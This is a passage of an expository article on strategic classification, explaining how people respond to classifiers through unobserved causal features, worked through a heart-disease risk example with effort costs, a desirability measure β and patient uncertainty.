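# Why people work on what a classifier cannot see: effort in unobserved causes of observed features

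## How people respond to a classifier, and what a causal graph adds

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged know or can guess the rule and change something about themselves to get a better result. A bank scores loan applicants, a university ranks candidates, and a doctor sorts patients by their risk of heart disease. Each sets a classifier, a rule that turns measured facts about a person into a score or a yes-or-no decision, and the person has time to work on those facts before the decision is made. The field uses two terms from economics, calling whoever sets the classifier the principal and the person being scored the agent.

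Agents can also change many things that the principal never measures. A doctor can measure a patient's cholesterol with a blood test but has only her word for what she eats. Diet earns no points by itself, but it affects cholesterol, so a patient who cares about her score may still change what she eats. For some patients this is the easiest way to improve the blood test, while for others it is easier to take a pill. A patient's choice depends on how strongly each option affects her cholesterol and how hard each change is for her. Stating both exactly takes a little formalism.

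### A game in which the principal moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that most of the field starts from. Its opening example is school admissions. Studies had found that pupils do better at school the more books their parents own, so an admissions office that fits a model to past pupils will give the number of books some weight. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the model can buy books that nobody reads. The number of books is a proxy, an observed quantity that the school rewards because it is correlated with something the school cares about. That correlation held only while parents had no reason to buy books to influence admissions. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

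The paper calls the principal Jury and the agent Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 to those it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. Contestant starts with features x, sees f, and may change her features to y at a cost c(x, y). She picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Going from rejection to acceptance gains her 2, so she moves only if f rejects x and some accepted y costs less than 2 to reach. She then moves to the accepted y with the lowest cost. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds, so Jury has to choose f with Contestant's response in mind.

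Suppose, for example, that each book costs a family 0.02 on this scale, and that the school wants to admit families who owned at least 150 books before they heard of the rule. A bar at 150 fails, because a family with 51 books will buy another 99 for 1.98 and get in. A bar at 249 works. A family with 150 books buys 99 more and gets in, while a family with 149 would need 100 more, at a cost of 2, and does not buy them. The school admits exactly the families it wanted, but every family that began with 150 to 248 books has to buy more to get a place the school wanted to give it anyway.

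Jury can compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are as simple as these, with each state costing the same wherever the family started. Hardt and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for general costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time method finds even a local optimum, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

Hardt and colleagues call a verdict correct when f, applied to the features Contestant ends up with, agrees with the true label of the features she started with, so nothing she does in between can change that label. Podimata (2025) surveys the work that followed in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* and notes that under this assumption every adaptation looked like gaming, something for the principal to suppress. The assumption is about right for an applicant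 who opens extra credit cards, since the cards make her no more likely to repay, but it is wrong for one who studies harder to clear an admission threshold, because studying makes her a better student.

### Effort that the principal cannot see

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, included the student who raises her score by studying. In their model, the principal sees features, such as a test score, but not the effort the agent chose to put in behind them. The agent's effort profile lists how much effort she puts into each activity. For example, a job applicant can prepare for an interview by learning the material or by memorising answers from the internet, and the interviewer hears good answers either way. An interviewer who could watch the preparation would reward the learning. Economists have studied such problems for decades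 in principal-agent theory. One example is moral hazard in insurance, where the company sees the claims but not how careful the client was.

Kleinberg and Raghavan reject two simple ways for a principal to prevent gaming. The first is to keep the rule secret, but people work out much of it from the decisions, and secrecy favours insiders. The second is to use a rule that no behaviour can affect, but this also removes any chance of getting agents to do something useful.

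The working distinction between useful and useless responses comes from *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020). A response is improvement if it raises the outcome the principal cares about, and gaming if it raises the prediction without changing the outcome. The formal definition averages the change in the outcome over everyone who faces the rule. Real cases are hard to sort because one has to know what causes the outcome, and a correlation in past data does not establish that. Miller and colleagues give the example of employers who reward punctuality in the hope of making staff more productive, a policy that seems sensible but, on the evidence they cite, does not work.

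An observed feature is one the principal can measure and may give weight in the classifier. An unobserved feature is one the agent can change but the principal cannot measure, so its weight is zero. The agent can still observe it, as when a patient knows what she ate last night and can eat something else tomorrow. Statisticians often also use "unobserved" for a background factor that affects the outcome but that nobody chooses. The unobserved value u in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) is closer to this second sense. It enters the outcome alongside the features that agents adapt, but agents cannot put effort into changing u itself.

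The doctor could ask patients about their habits, but patients under-report their drinking and lie about smoking, as Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*. In their heart-disease example, the doctor's classifier leaves such habits out. A patient who falsely claims to have quit smoking has changed a report but no feature. Zapzalka and colleagues (2025) take up the problem of measuring how common such misreporting is in *Disentangling Misreporting from Genuine Adaptation in Strategic Settings*, using data from Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme.

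### The causal graph and the contribution matrix

If the classifier puts zero weight on diet, the only reason to change diet is its effect on other features. Efthymiou and colleagues track these indirect effects with a causal graph. Each feature is a point, and an arrow runs from one feature to another if changing the first changes the second. The number on the arrow is how much the second feature changes when the first goes up by one unit, and it can be negative. A feature is upstream of another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. They assume that effects are linear, so doubling a change upstream doubles the resulting change downstream, and that the arrows never form a loop. Real bodies and careers sometimes violate both assumptions, but the calculations depend on them.

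Suppose we measure three features of a patient, exercise (feature 1), body fat (feature 2) and blood pressure (feature 3), each on a scale where higher is healthier. One more unit of exercise improves body fat by 0.5 and blood pressure by 0.2, and one unit of improvement in body fat improves blood pressure by 0.4. These numbers are made up for illustration.

Exercise affects blood pressure both directly and through body fat. The direct effect is 0.2. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, because a unit of exercise improves body fat by 0.5, and 0.4 of that improvement passes on to blood pressure. The total effect is 0.4, twice the direct effect. We can calculate the total effect in any graph by multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the results.

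The contribution matrix C holds the result of this calculation for every pair of features. Its entry in row i and column j is the total change in feature j from one unit of effort on feature i. The diagonal entries are all 1, since a unit of effort on a feature moves that feature by one unit.

| One unit of effort on | Exercise | Body fat | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
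| Body fat | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With eight or eighty features nobody wants to trace paths by hand, and there is a shortcut. Write the arrows themselves into a matrix A, the adjacency matrix, with 0 wherever there is no arrow. Here A has three entries that are not zero: 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying A by itself gives the effects that travel along exactly two arrows, because the entry for i and j in A² adds up, over every possible stop n, the arrow from i to n times the arrow from n to j. In the example only one two-arrow path exists, from exercise through body fat to blood pressure, so A² has a single entry, 0.2. A³ is zero, as there are no paths of three arrows. The contribution matrix is the sum of the powers:

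C = I + A + A²

where I, the identity matrix, supplies the ones on the diagonal. Efthymiou and colleagues prove the general version by induction on the length of the path. In a graph without circles no path can have more arrows than there are features, so the sum always comes to an end, and a computer finds it quickly even when the number of separate paths is very large.

The classifier is a list of weights h, one for each feature. If the doctor scores only blood pressure, h = (0, 0, 1). Each unit of a feature adds that feature's row of C times h to the score. For all the features together this is Ch, which here equals (0.4, 0.4, 1). Each unit of exercise therefore adds 0.4 to the score, even though exercise has zero weight and the doctor may not know that the patient exercises. Body fat also adds 0.4, although its arrow into blood pressure is twice as strong as exercise's.

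Weight and contribution can differ for observed features too. Suppose the doctor starts to measure body fat and gives it the same weight as blood pressure, so that h = (0, 1, 1). The contributions become 0.9, 1.4 and 1. An agent who looked only at the published weights would miss that a unit of effort on body fat now adds 0.4 more to the score than a unit on blood pressure. The difference arises because body fat counts directly and also through its effect on blood pressure.

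### The agent's problem

Suppose that the patient's score is short of the threshold by an amount α. Her effort profile e lists the effort she puts directly into each feature, and her score goes up by the effort on each feature times that feature's contribution. In the model of Efthymiou and colleagues she looks for the cheapest profile that closes the gap. In symbols, for three features:

minimise Cost(e) subject to (Ch)₁e₁ + (Ch)₂e₂ + (Ch)₃e₃ ≥ α

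Efforts are zero or positive. That loses nothing, since an agent who gains by lowering a feature can turn its scale upside down.

If the doctor scores only blood pressure and the gap is 1, the condition is 0.4e₁ + 0.4e₂ + e₃ ≥ 1. The patient can meet it with 2.5 units of exercise alone, or with one unit of direct effort on blood pressure, which in practice means medication. She can also combine one unit of exercise, half a unit of work on body fat and 0.4 units of medication. Her blood pressure improves by exactly one unit in each case, so the doctor cannot tell them apart.

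Which of them has the lowest cost depends on the cost of each unit of effort and on how that cost changes as effort grows. Under linear cost, each further unit of effort on a feature costs the same as the one before. For example, the thirtieth pill costs the same as the first. Under convex cost, each further unit on the same feature costs more. One evening a week at the gym is easy to arrange, but a fifth means giving up something the patient would rather keep.

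Efthymiou and colleagues cover both with one formula,

Cost(e) = (c₁e₁ᵖ + c₂e₂ᵖ + c₃e₃ᵖ)^(1/p)

in which each c sets how expensive a feature is to work on, and p is a number from 1 upwards. Setting p = 1 gives linear cost. For larger p the root on the outside hides the rising price, because doubling every effort merely doubles the total. But the profile with the smallest root is also the profile with the smallest sum inside it, so one can drop the root without changing the agent's choice. With p = 2 and every c equal to 1, the first unit on a feature then costs 1, the second 3 and the third 5. Two units on one feature cost 4, while one unit on each of two features costs 2. Under linear cost with the same prices both come to 2. That is why an agent with linear costs can get by with a single feature and one with convex costs spreads her effort. According to Podimata, p = 1 and p = 2 are the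 values researchers use most.

The set-up assumes that the patient knows the doctor's weights, every number in the causal graph, and how far she is from the threshold. This is a strong assumption, and Podimata says that agents seldom have full information about the rule. The threshold is easier to drop. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies the advice that lenders and others give to people with unfavourable scores. It looks for the action that maximises the score minus the action's cost, without a threshold. Contributions enter this version in the same way.

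### Weight, cause and what the principal wants

Three easily confused questions about a feature can have different answers: whether the classifier gives it weight, whether it causes the outcome, and whether the principal wants people to change it. A school's classifier gives weight to books in the attic, even though they don't affect the outcome and are of no use to the school. A doctor who cannot see a patient's diet gives it no weight, but diet affects the heart and the doctor would be glad to see it change.

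The early models did not clearly separate a feature's weight in the classifier from its effect on the outcome. Avasarala and colleagues separate them with two matrices. The contribution matrix maps effort to changes in features, which the classifier's weights convert into a change in score. The second matrix maps the same effort to a change in the true outcome. Buying a book for the attic has a 1 in the first matrix and a 0 in the second, because it changes a feature but not the outcome. Miller and colleagues show that a rule with weight only on a non-causal feature can still bring improvement if working on the cause takes little enough effort. Keeping the matrices separate helps avoid judging a rule only by whether its weighted features are causes.

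Causal knowledge alone doesn't determine which features the principal wants agents to work on. Efthymiou and colleagues call a feature desirable if the principal would like agents to work on it, whether or not anyone observes it. The classifier gives weight to cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease, so a patient who lowers it with statins has improved her health without gaming the classifier. Her doctor would still rather she changed her diet, because the drugs can have serious side effects and leave her habits as they were. Cholesterol is therefore an undesirable feature in their terms. The label applies to direct effort on cholesterol, so the doctor is still happy for it to fall as a result of better meals.

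Someone other than the principal may decide which effort is desirable. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, describe a video platform that promotes what it expects to be popular. If a clickbait title draws more clicks, the video really has become more popular, and its maker has not fooled the algorithm. The platform may still dislike the result, because a reputation for clickbait puts off advertisers and viewers. In their model, an outside stakeholder, who might represent a regulator or the public, scores each feature by how much agents ought to work on it, and the principal must accept those scores.

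## A heart-disease risk classifier that ignores diet and exercise

The paper on desirable effort profiles gives numbers for its heart-disease example, so we can calculate what a patient would do. Efthymiou and colleagues use eight features that people can change and leave out those they cannot, such as age. Four are habits: alcohol, diet, physical activity and smoking. The other four are medical markers: diabetes, blood lipids (cholesterol and other fats in the blood), blood pressure and obesity. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as the healthiest value, so a non-smoker has a 1 on smoking.

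The doctor can measure the markers but not the habits, so the classifier gives every habit a weight of zero. The habits are the desirable features here, and the markers, which a patient can improve directly with medication, are the undesirable ones.

Real risk scores such as Framingham, SCORE and QRISK2 also rely mainly on established medical risk factors and include little about lifestyle apart from smoking. But lifestyle has a large effect. In the INTERHEART study, nine factors, including smoking, diet, physical activity and alcohol, accounted for 90% of the risk of a heart attack across the male population and 94% across the female population.

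### The arrows from habits to markers

The table lists how much one unit of effort on each habit improves each marker in the model.

| One unit of effort on | Diabetes | Blood lipids | Blood pressure | Obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Diet | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Activity | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Smoking | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0 |
| The marker itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

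Every arrow runs from a habit to a marker, so no effect passes through more than one arrow, and the contribution matrix is I + A. Efthymiou and colleagues consider four classifiers that each score a single marker. Under the classifier that scores only diabetes, the contributions are the numbers in the diabetes column, and the other three markers contribute nothing.

The arrow weights come from a survey by Hasani and colleagues (2024), who asked experts about the causes of early death from cardiovascular disease. The experts rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that one factor causes another, and Hasani and colleagues converted the ratings into an agreement score between 0 and 1. Efthymiou and colleagues kept the links that scored above 0.5 and rescaled them so that a score of 0.5 became a weight of 0 and a score of 1 stayed at 1. The weight of 0.84 from diet to diabetes therefore corresponds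 to an agreement score of 0.92.

The score of 0.84 means the experts were nearly sure that diet affects diabetes. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, and experts can be sure of a small effect. But the model uses 0.84 as an effect size, so one unit of better diet improves the diabetes marker by 0.84 units. The scores measure confidence, which may be why activity has the same 0.82 for all four markers, since identical effects on all four would be a strange coincidence.

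Agreement scores also cannot show that an action makes a feature worse. Smoking has an arrow of 0 to obesity because the experts did not agree that it causes obesity. But people who stop smoking often gain weight, so the true arrow from not smoking to a healthy weight is probably negative. A patient whose doctor scored only weight would then have a reason to keep smoking, and the model leaves out this incentive.

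### Linear cost: one feature takes all the effort

Suppose a patient knows the classifier and the table, and her score is α points below the threshold. If α is zero or negative, she has already passed and does nothing, however bad her habits are. Otherwise, she wants to gain α points with as little effort as possible.

If one unit of effort on a feature adds k points and costs c, then under linear cost every point gained through that feature costs c/k. The patient puts α/k units of effort into the feature with the lowest cost per point, which is the one with the highest k/c, and none into the others.

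To prove this, let π be the lowest price. Every feature's price is at least π, so its cost per unit, c, is at least πk. Adding this up over all the effort in a profile shows that the total cost is at least π times the points gained. Any profile that closes the gap therefore costs at least πα, and it costs exactly πα if the patient gets all her points from the feature with the lowest price. If two features tie for the lowest price, she can also divide her effort between them at the same total cost.

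Suppose the rule scores only blood pressure, and changing any feature by one unit takes one unit of effort. Gaining a point then takes 1 unit of effort through medication, 1.16 through smoking less, 1.19 through diet, 1.22 through activity and 1.61 through drinking less, so the patient takes the medication and changes nothing else.

The other three classifiers give the same result. In each, the scored marker contributes 1 to the score, and no habit contributes more than 0.86. With linear and equal costs, none of the four classifiers gets a patient to work on a habit.

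Efthymiou and colleagues state the condition for the opposite result. If some desirable feature has a strictly higher ratio of contribution to cost than every undesirable feature, all the effort goes to desirable features. Under the diabetes rule, for example, the patient would change only her diet if a unit of diet cost her less than 84% of what a unit of medication costs, provided the costs of her other habits had not also fallen. At 85%, she would rely on medication alone.

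### Convex cost: effort on every feature that helps

Under convex cost, each additional point costs the patient more as she does more of the same thing. She starts with whatever costs least, then moves some effort elsewhere once the next point costs less there. Her profile has the lowest cost when the next point costs the same through every feature she is working on.

This condition gives the formula. A feature with effort e adds ceᵖ to the sum inside the root, so one more small unit of effort adds pceᵖ⁻¹ per unit. That unit brings k points, so the next point costs pceᵖ⁻¹/k. Setting this equal across features and solving for e gives

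e is proportional to (k/c)^(1/(p−1))

The patient increases all her efforts by the same factor until she has gained α points. With p = 2 and equal costs, the exponent is 1, so she puts effort into each feature in proportion to its contribution.

Suppose that a patient is scored only on diabetes, has p = 2 and equal costs, and has a gap of 0.5. Her cheapest profile is:

- medication for diabetes: 0.188
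- diet: 0.158
- activity: 0.154
- smoking: 0.098
- alcohol: 0.019

Medication is still the largest single item, but it contributes only 0.188 of the 0.5 points she needs, and the habits contribute the other 0.312. This mixture costs 0.31, whereas medication alone would cost 0.50. Under linear cost, medication alone would still cost 0.50, but the mixture would cost 0.62, the sum of its efforts.

The value of p determines how strongly the patient favours the features with high contributions. With p = 3 the exponent is 1/2, so under the diabetes rule diet gets 92% as much effort as medication. With p = 1.1 the exponent is 10, and diet gets 17% as much. As p approaches 1, the solution approaches the linear one, in which all the effort goes to medication.

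For any p above 1, a patient puts some effort into every feature with a positive contribution, because the first small amount is almost no burden. This assumption fits a short walk or one fewer drink a week fairly well, but it fits quitting smoking badly, since the first weeks without cigarettes are usually the hardest. If each new habit were very hard to start, a patient might well choose only one or two, or only the medication.

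In their later paper on fairness between groups, Efthymiou and colleagues drop the threshold and let agents maximise the score minus a quadratic cost. If an agent knows the rule and each feature has its own separate cost, her effort on a feature equals its contribution divided by its cost. She divides her effort in the same proportions as with p = 2, so the threshold affects only how much effort she makes in total.

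### What β measures

Efthymiou and colleagues use a number called β to describe how much of a profile's effort goes to desirable features. The length of a list of efforts is the square root of the sum of their squares. A profile is β-desirable if the length of its list of efforts on desirable features is at least β times the length of its full list. The largest β for which this holds is the ratio of the two lengths, called the profile's β here. It is 0 if all the effort goes to markers and 1 if all of it goes to habits.

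By Efthymiou and colleagues' definition of β, the habits part of an effort profile is longer than the markers part only when β is above about 0.71. If a patient puts 3 units into diet and 3 into medication, the desirable part has length 3 and the whole profile has length √18, or about 4.24, so β is about 0.71 even though she divided her effort equally. At a β of 0.5, the habits part is only 58% as long as the markers part. Efthymiou and colleagues expected all four classifiers to give a β above 0.5 at low uncertainty, and they describe this as more than half of the total magnitude of effort.

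Efthymiou and colleagues plot β for patients who are unsure of the classifier, but for a patient who knows it, β can be calculated from the table of contributions. Under the diabetes rule with p = 2 and equal costs, the squares of the four habits' contributions add up to 1.66, and the marker adds 1, so β is the square root of 1.66/2.66, or 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.78 for blood lipids, 0.80 for obesity and 0.85 for blood pressure, so all four values are above 0.71.

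With these costs, the effort put into a feature is proportional to the feature's contribution, so the points it brings are proportional to its contribution squared. β² is therefore the share of the points that come from habits. That share is 62% under the diabetes rule, 60% for lipids, 65% for obesity and 71% for blood pressure.

Blood pressure comes out best because all four habits affect it strongly. Diet and activity are about equally useful under every rule, so the differences come from alcohol and smoking. In the model, alcohol hardly affects diabetes or lipids, and smoking does not affect obesity.

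### Why patients work on habits that earn no points

Efthymiou and colleagues explain that patients put effort into their habits because each habit affects several markers at once. Changing one habit can therefore bring a larger improvement than treating the markers one at a time.

Diet's effect on several markers cannot explain why patients work on it under these four classifiers, because each classifier scores only one marker. If the doctor scores only diabetes, lowering blood pressure through diet does not improve the patient's score. She puts effort into diet because costs are convex, and if they were linear and equal she would take only the medication.

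The explanation does hold for a classifier that scores several markers. Suppose each of the four markers has a weight of 1/4. A unit of medication for one marker then adds only 0.25 to the score. A unit of effort on diet improves all four markers and adds (0.84 + 0.84 + 0.84 + 0.86)/4 = 0.845. A unit of effort adds 0.82 for activity, 0.43 for smoking and 0.375 for alcohol, so working on any habit adds more than medication for one marker. If costs are linear and equal, the patient works only on her diet, which adds the most, and β goes from 0 to 1.

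Diet can beat medication even when the weights are unequal. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, diet always contributes between 0.84 and 0.86, since it affects all the markers about equally. A marker contributes exactly its own weight, so diet beats medication whenever no single marker has more than 84% of the weight. This is true, for example, of a classifier that gives 80% to blood pressure and 20% to lipids.

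Efthymiou and colleagues say that their results extend to general classifiers, because any rule that scores only the markers is a combination of the four single-marker rules. The contributions under the mixed rule are the averages of those under the single-marker rules, but β does not combine in this way. With p = 2, the mixed rule has a β of 0.93, higher than that of any rule it combines.

The table compares the five rules for different values of p, with equal costs throughout.

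| Markers scored | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Blood lipids | 0 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Obesity | 0 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| All four, equally | 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

More convex costs raise β under the single-marker rules and lower it under the mixed rule. In both cases, convexity leads the patient to shift some effort away from the best single option. Under a single-marker rule, that option is the medication. Under the mixed rule it is diet, so she shifts some effort from diet to four kinds of medication. At p = 3, the mixed rule has a slightly lower β than the blood-pressure rule.

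At p = 2, β rises to 0.93 even though the division of effort, counted in plain units, hardly changes. Habits get 70% of the units under the diabetes rule and 71% under the mixed rule. β rises because the remaining effort is now spread over four markers, and four small efforts have a shorter length than one large effort of the same total. Habits do bring a larger share of the points under the mixed rule, 87% instead of 62%. But a doctor who wants fewer prescriptions might care more about plain units, and by that measure the mixed rule is only slightly better for patients with p = 2.

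### How much depends on the arrows and the costs

All of these results are calculations, and Efthymiou and colleagues did not observe any patients. The arrows measure agreement, not effect, so the true effects may be smaller. If every arrow is half as strong, with p = 2 and equal costs, β falls to between 0.52 and 0.62 under the single-marker rules, so medication outweighs the habits. Under the mixed rule it falls only to 0.79. With linear cost, diet still beats medication under the mixed rule even if every arrow is a third as strong, because its contribution of 0.28 is above 0.25.

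A missing arrow could matter just as much. Obesity makes diabetes more likely, but the model has no arrow from one to the other. If we add one with a strength of 0.2, better diet also improves diabetes by reducing obesity, which adds 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.17 to diet's contribution under the diabetes rule. The total becomes 1.01, just above the 1 for medication, so a patient with linear and equal costs would switch from medication to diet. The experts may already have included this path when they rated the link between diet and diabetes, in which case adding the arrow would count it twice.

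The assumption that all changes take equal effort per unit is harder to defend. Since a unit is the whole distance from the least healthy value to the healthiest, the assumption implies that going from the worst diet to the best is as hard as using drugs to bring blood pressure from its worst value to its best. For many patients, taking a daily tablet is much easier, which is one reason a doctor would worry about them relying on it.

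Suppose the cost c is three times as high for every habit as for every marker. With p = 2, β falls to between 0.38 and 0.47 under the single-marker rules and to 0.66 under the mixed rule, so medication outweighs the habits under all five rules. A patient with linear costs would still choose diet under the mixed rule, because diet contributes 3.38 times as much as a marker and its cost is only three times as high.

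Patients also differ in what they can still improve. The model puts no upper limit on effort, so it assigns a non-smoker the same effort on smoking as a heavy smoker with the same gap. If we remove smoking from the non-smoker's options, β under the blood-pressure rule falls from 0.85 to 0.80. If she also eats well and exercises, she has little left to change except her medication, and the doctor would presumably not object to her changing only that.

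### Choosing the weights

So far the classifier has been fixed, but a doctor who chooses its weights wants a rule that predicts heart disease well and keeps β at or above some minimum. How hard it is to find one depends on whether the acceptable rules form a convex set, which means that the average of any two acceptable rules is also acceptable. If they do, and the measure of error is also convex, standard optimisation methods can find the most accurate acceptable rule. Finding the best rule in a non-convex set is typically NP-hard in the worst case.

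Efthymiou and colleagues show that the set is not convex in general. One of their examples has two desirable features, which we can call diet and exercise, and one undesirable feature, medication, with p = 2, equal costs and a minimum β of 0.71. The features' contributions are 1, 0 and 1 under one rule, and 0, 1 and 1 under another. Both rules just reach the minimum, because the patient puts as much effort into one habit as into medication. The average of the two rules has contributions of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Its β is only 0.58, because averaging halves the contribution of each habit but leaves medication's unchanged.

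The same thing can happen under linear cost. In another of their examples, two desirable features contribute 4 and 7 under one rule and 7 and 4 under the other, while the better of two undesirable features contributes 6 under both. Under either rule, all the effort goes to the desirable feature that contributes 7. Under the average of the two rules, each desirable feature contributes 5.5, so all the effort goes to the undesirable feature that contributes 6.

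These examples assume that the principal can produce any pattern of contributions. In the heart example, the doctor can only put weight on the four markers, and the problem disappears if p = 2 and costs are equal. Diet and activity affect every marker, so averaging two rules does not weaken them. Any mixture of the four markers with positive weights has a β of at least 0.78, the value for lipids alone. The mixtures that reach a higher target also form a convex set, and no mixture does noticeably better than equal weights. A different causal graph could bring the problem back.

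For the general case, Efthymiou and colleagues offer two ways around it. One is to pick a single desirable feature. A rule is then acceptable if that feature's contribution, relative to its cost, is at least a fixed multiple of a combined measure of all the other features' contributions. For every p from 1 to 3, this combined measure is a norm, or generalised length, so its value for the average of two rules is never larger than the average of its values for each rule. The acceptable rules therefore form a convex set. Above 3, the measure loses this property and the proof fails.

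Efthymiou and colleagues argue that a principal might want to concentrate on one feature anyway, because it gives people less to think about. But then every other feature counts as undesirable. If the doctor picks diet, a patient who starts to exercise lowers β. Under the diabetes rule with p = 2, the doctor's choice reduces β from 0.79 to 0.52 even though nobody has changed what they do.

The other way is to limit the combined contribution of the undesirable features instead of aiming for a particular β. The rules that satisfy such a limit form a convex set for p from 1 to 3, however many desirable features there are. The limit alone does not guarantee any value of β, because it controls only one side of the comparison. A rule with tiny weights on every feature would satisfy it, and if the threshold shrank in proportion, patients would behave exactly as before, so the limit is useful only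 if something else fixes the overall size of the weights.

In the heart example, the doctor can do this by requiring positive weights that add up to 1. With p = 2, the combined contribution of the markers is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is 1 if one marker has all the weight and 0.5 if all four have equal weight. A limit of 0.6 means that no marker can have more than about 54% of the weight. Diet and activity together always contribute at least 1.17, so with equal costs β cannot fall below 0.89. The doctor could then look for the rule within this limit that best predicts heart disease. Efthymiou and colleagues did not measure predictive accuracy in the heart example, so their results do not show how much accuracy the doctor would lose by spreading the weight.

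## The same patients when they do not know the classifier

So far the patient has known exactly how much weight the doctor gives each marker, but most patients can only guess. Efthymiou and colleagues model the guess as a normal distribution, with an expected value and a variance for each weight. The less sure the patient is, the larger the variance. She can be unsure of the strengths of the arrows in the same way, although she always knows which features affect which. She also still knows how far she is from the threshold, as a loan applicant can know her credit score and the bank's cut-off without knowing what goes into the score.

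No plan is now certain to work. If δ is the chance of failure she will tolerate, her problem becomes

minimise Cost(e) subject to P[(Ch)₁e₁ + ... + (Ch)₈e₈ ≥ α] ≥ 1 − δ

The square brackets contain the old condition, that her gain in score covers the gap α. P is the probability that this condition holds according to her own beliefs, which may be wrong.

If the gain is normally distributed with mean M and standard deviation S, the condition simplifies to

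M − zS ≥ α

where z depends on the chance of passing she wants: 0 for an even chance, 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90% and 1.64 for 95%. A plan that closes the gap only on average therefore works half the time. More of the same effort raises M and S by the same factor, so if M is smaller than zS, no amount of it is enough and she has to change the mix.

### When she can find the cheapest plan

Efthymiou and colleagues prove that the problem is convex if she is unsure of the weights or of the arrows, but not both, and wants at least an even chance. Standard software can then quickly find the plan that takes the least effort. The proof requires the gain to be normally distributed, which it always is when the weights are uncertain. When the arrows are uncertain, the gain is normal if no path has more than one arrow, as in the heart example. On a longer path, the effect is a product of uncertain numbers,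 and the product of two normal variables is not normal.

The same difficulty arises when she is unsure of both the arrows and the weights, because each contribution multiplies an arrow by a weight. Efthymiou and colleagues conclude that this case is non-convex, so finding the best plan may be NP-hard. The counterexample in their February 2025 preprint has a single feature whose weight and effect are each as likely to be negative as positive. No effort gives that agent a better than even chance of success, so the example shows the difficulty only for agents who would accept even odds or worse. The problem may well also be non-convex for agents who want better odds and have several features, but the example does not prove it.

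### Expected contribution and variance

The solution is easiest to read when the uncertainties about different features' contributions are uncorrelated. With p = 2 and equal costs,

effort on a feature = λ × expected contribution / (k₁ + k₂ × variance)

where λ, k₁ and k₂ are positive and the same for every feature. Effort rises with what the patient expects a feature to contribute and falls with how unsure she is of it. If she is equally unsure of every feature, the variance has no effect on how she divides her effort.

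This formula applies to the heart example when the patient knows the rule but not the arrows. Suppose she knows that the doctor scores only diabetes. Medication for diabetes contributes exactly 1, so only the contributions of the habits have variance. Uncertainty about the arrows therefore shifts her effort towards medication, which she can always rely on to pass.

Uncertainty also changes the result for linear costs, where an informed patient needs to work on only one feature. Suppose two features each contribute 1 on average, with independent uncertainties and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a 90% chance of passing, a patient who does not know the classifier needs 2.78 units of effort per point of gap if she works on one feature, but only 1.83 if she divides her effort equally between the two. Dividing her effort reduces her risk, as splitting money between two stocks does for an investor.

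### Why changing a habit is riskier

In their simulations, Efthymiou and colleagues make the patient unsure of the weights instead of the arrows. She knows that the habits have zero weight. Under the diabetes rule, she expects a weight of 1 on diabetes and 0 on each other marker, but she treats the four weights as independent, each with variance σ².

Medication for diabetes moves one marker, so the variance of its contribution is σ². Diet moves all four, and each uncertain weight adds to the variance in proportion to the square of diet's effect on that marker:

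(0.84² + 0.84² + 0.84² + 0.86²)σ² ≈ 2.86σ²

So diet is expected to contribute less than medication, and it has almost three times the variance. The last two columns of the table give the chance of passing that a patient can approach, but never reach, by putting more and more effort into one feature.

| Effort on | Expected contribution | Variance | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
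| Diabetes medication | 1 | 1.00σ² | 98% | 84% |
| Diet | 0.84 | 2.86σ² | 84% | 69% |
| Activity | 0.82 | 2.69σ² | 84% | 69% |
| Smoking | 0.52 | 1.13σ² | 84% | 69% |
| Alcohol | 0.10 | 0.82σ² | 59% | 54% |

No combination of features does better than the medication. Only the markers affect the score, so a plan matters only through the change it makes to each of them. Write the four changes as a list m, with diabetes first. The expected gain is m₁, and the standard deviation is σ times the length of m. A list is never shorter than one of its entries, so M/S is at most 1/σ, and it reaches 1/σ only when nothing but diabetes changes. The patient can therefore meet her condition only if

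δ > Φ(−1/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. She has to accept a risk of failure above about 0.02 at σ = 0.5 and above about 0.16 at σ = 1. An informed patient, by contrast, can always pass if she makes enough effort.

Efthymiou and colleagues generalize this limit in their Lemma 5, but the preprint has the inverse of Φ where it should have Φ. The lemma also requires an invertible covariance matrix. The covariance matrix in the heart example is not invertible, because only four uncertain weights determine the contributions of eight features.

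### What the simulations found

Efthymiou and colleagues plotted β, their measure of how much effort goes to habits, for all four single-marker rules. β decreases with σ and increases with δ. The level of uncertainty doesn't affect β when δ = 0.5, and the distance to the threshold never affects it.

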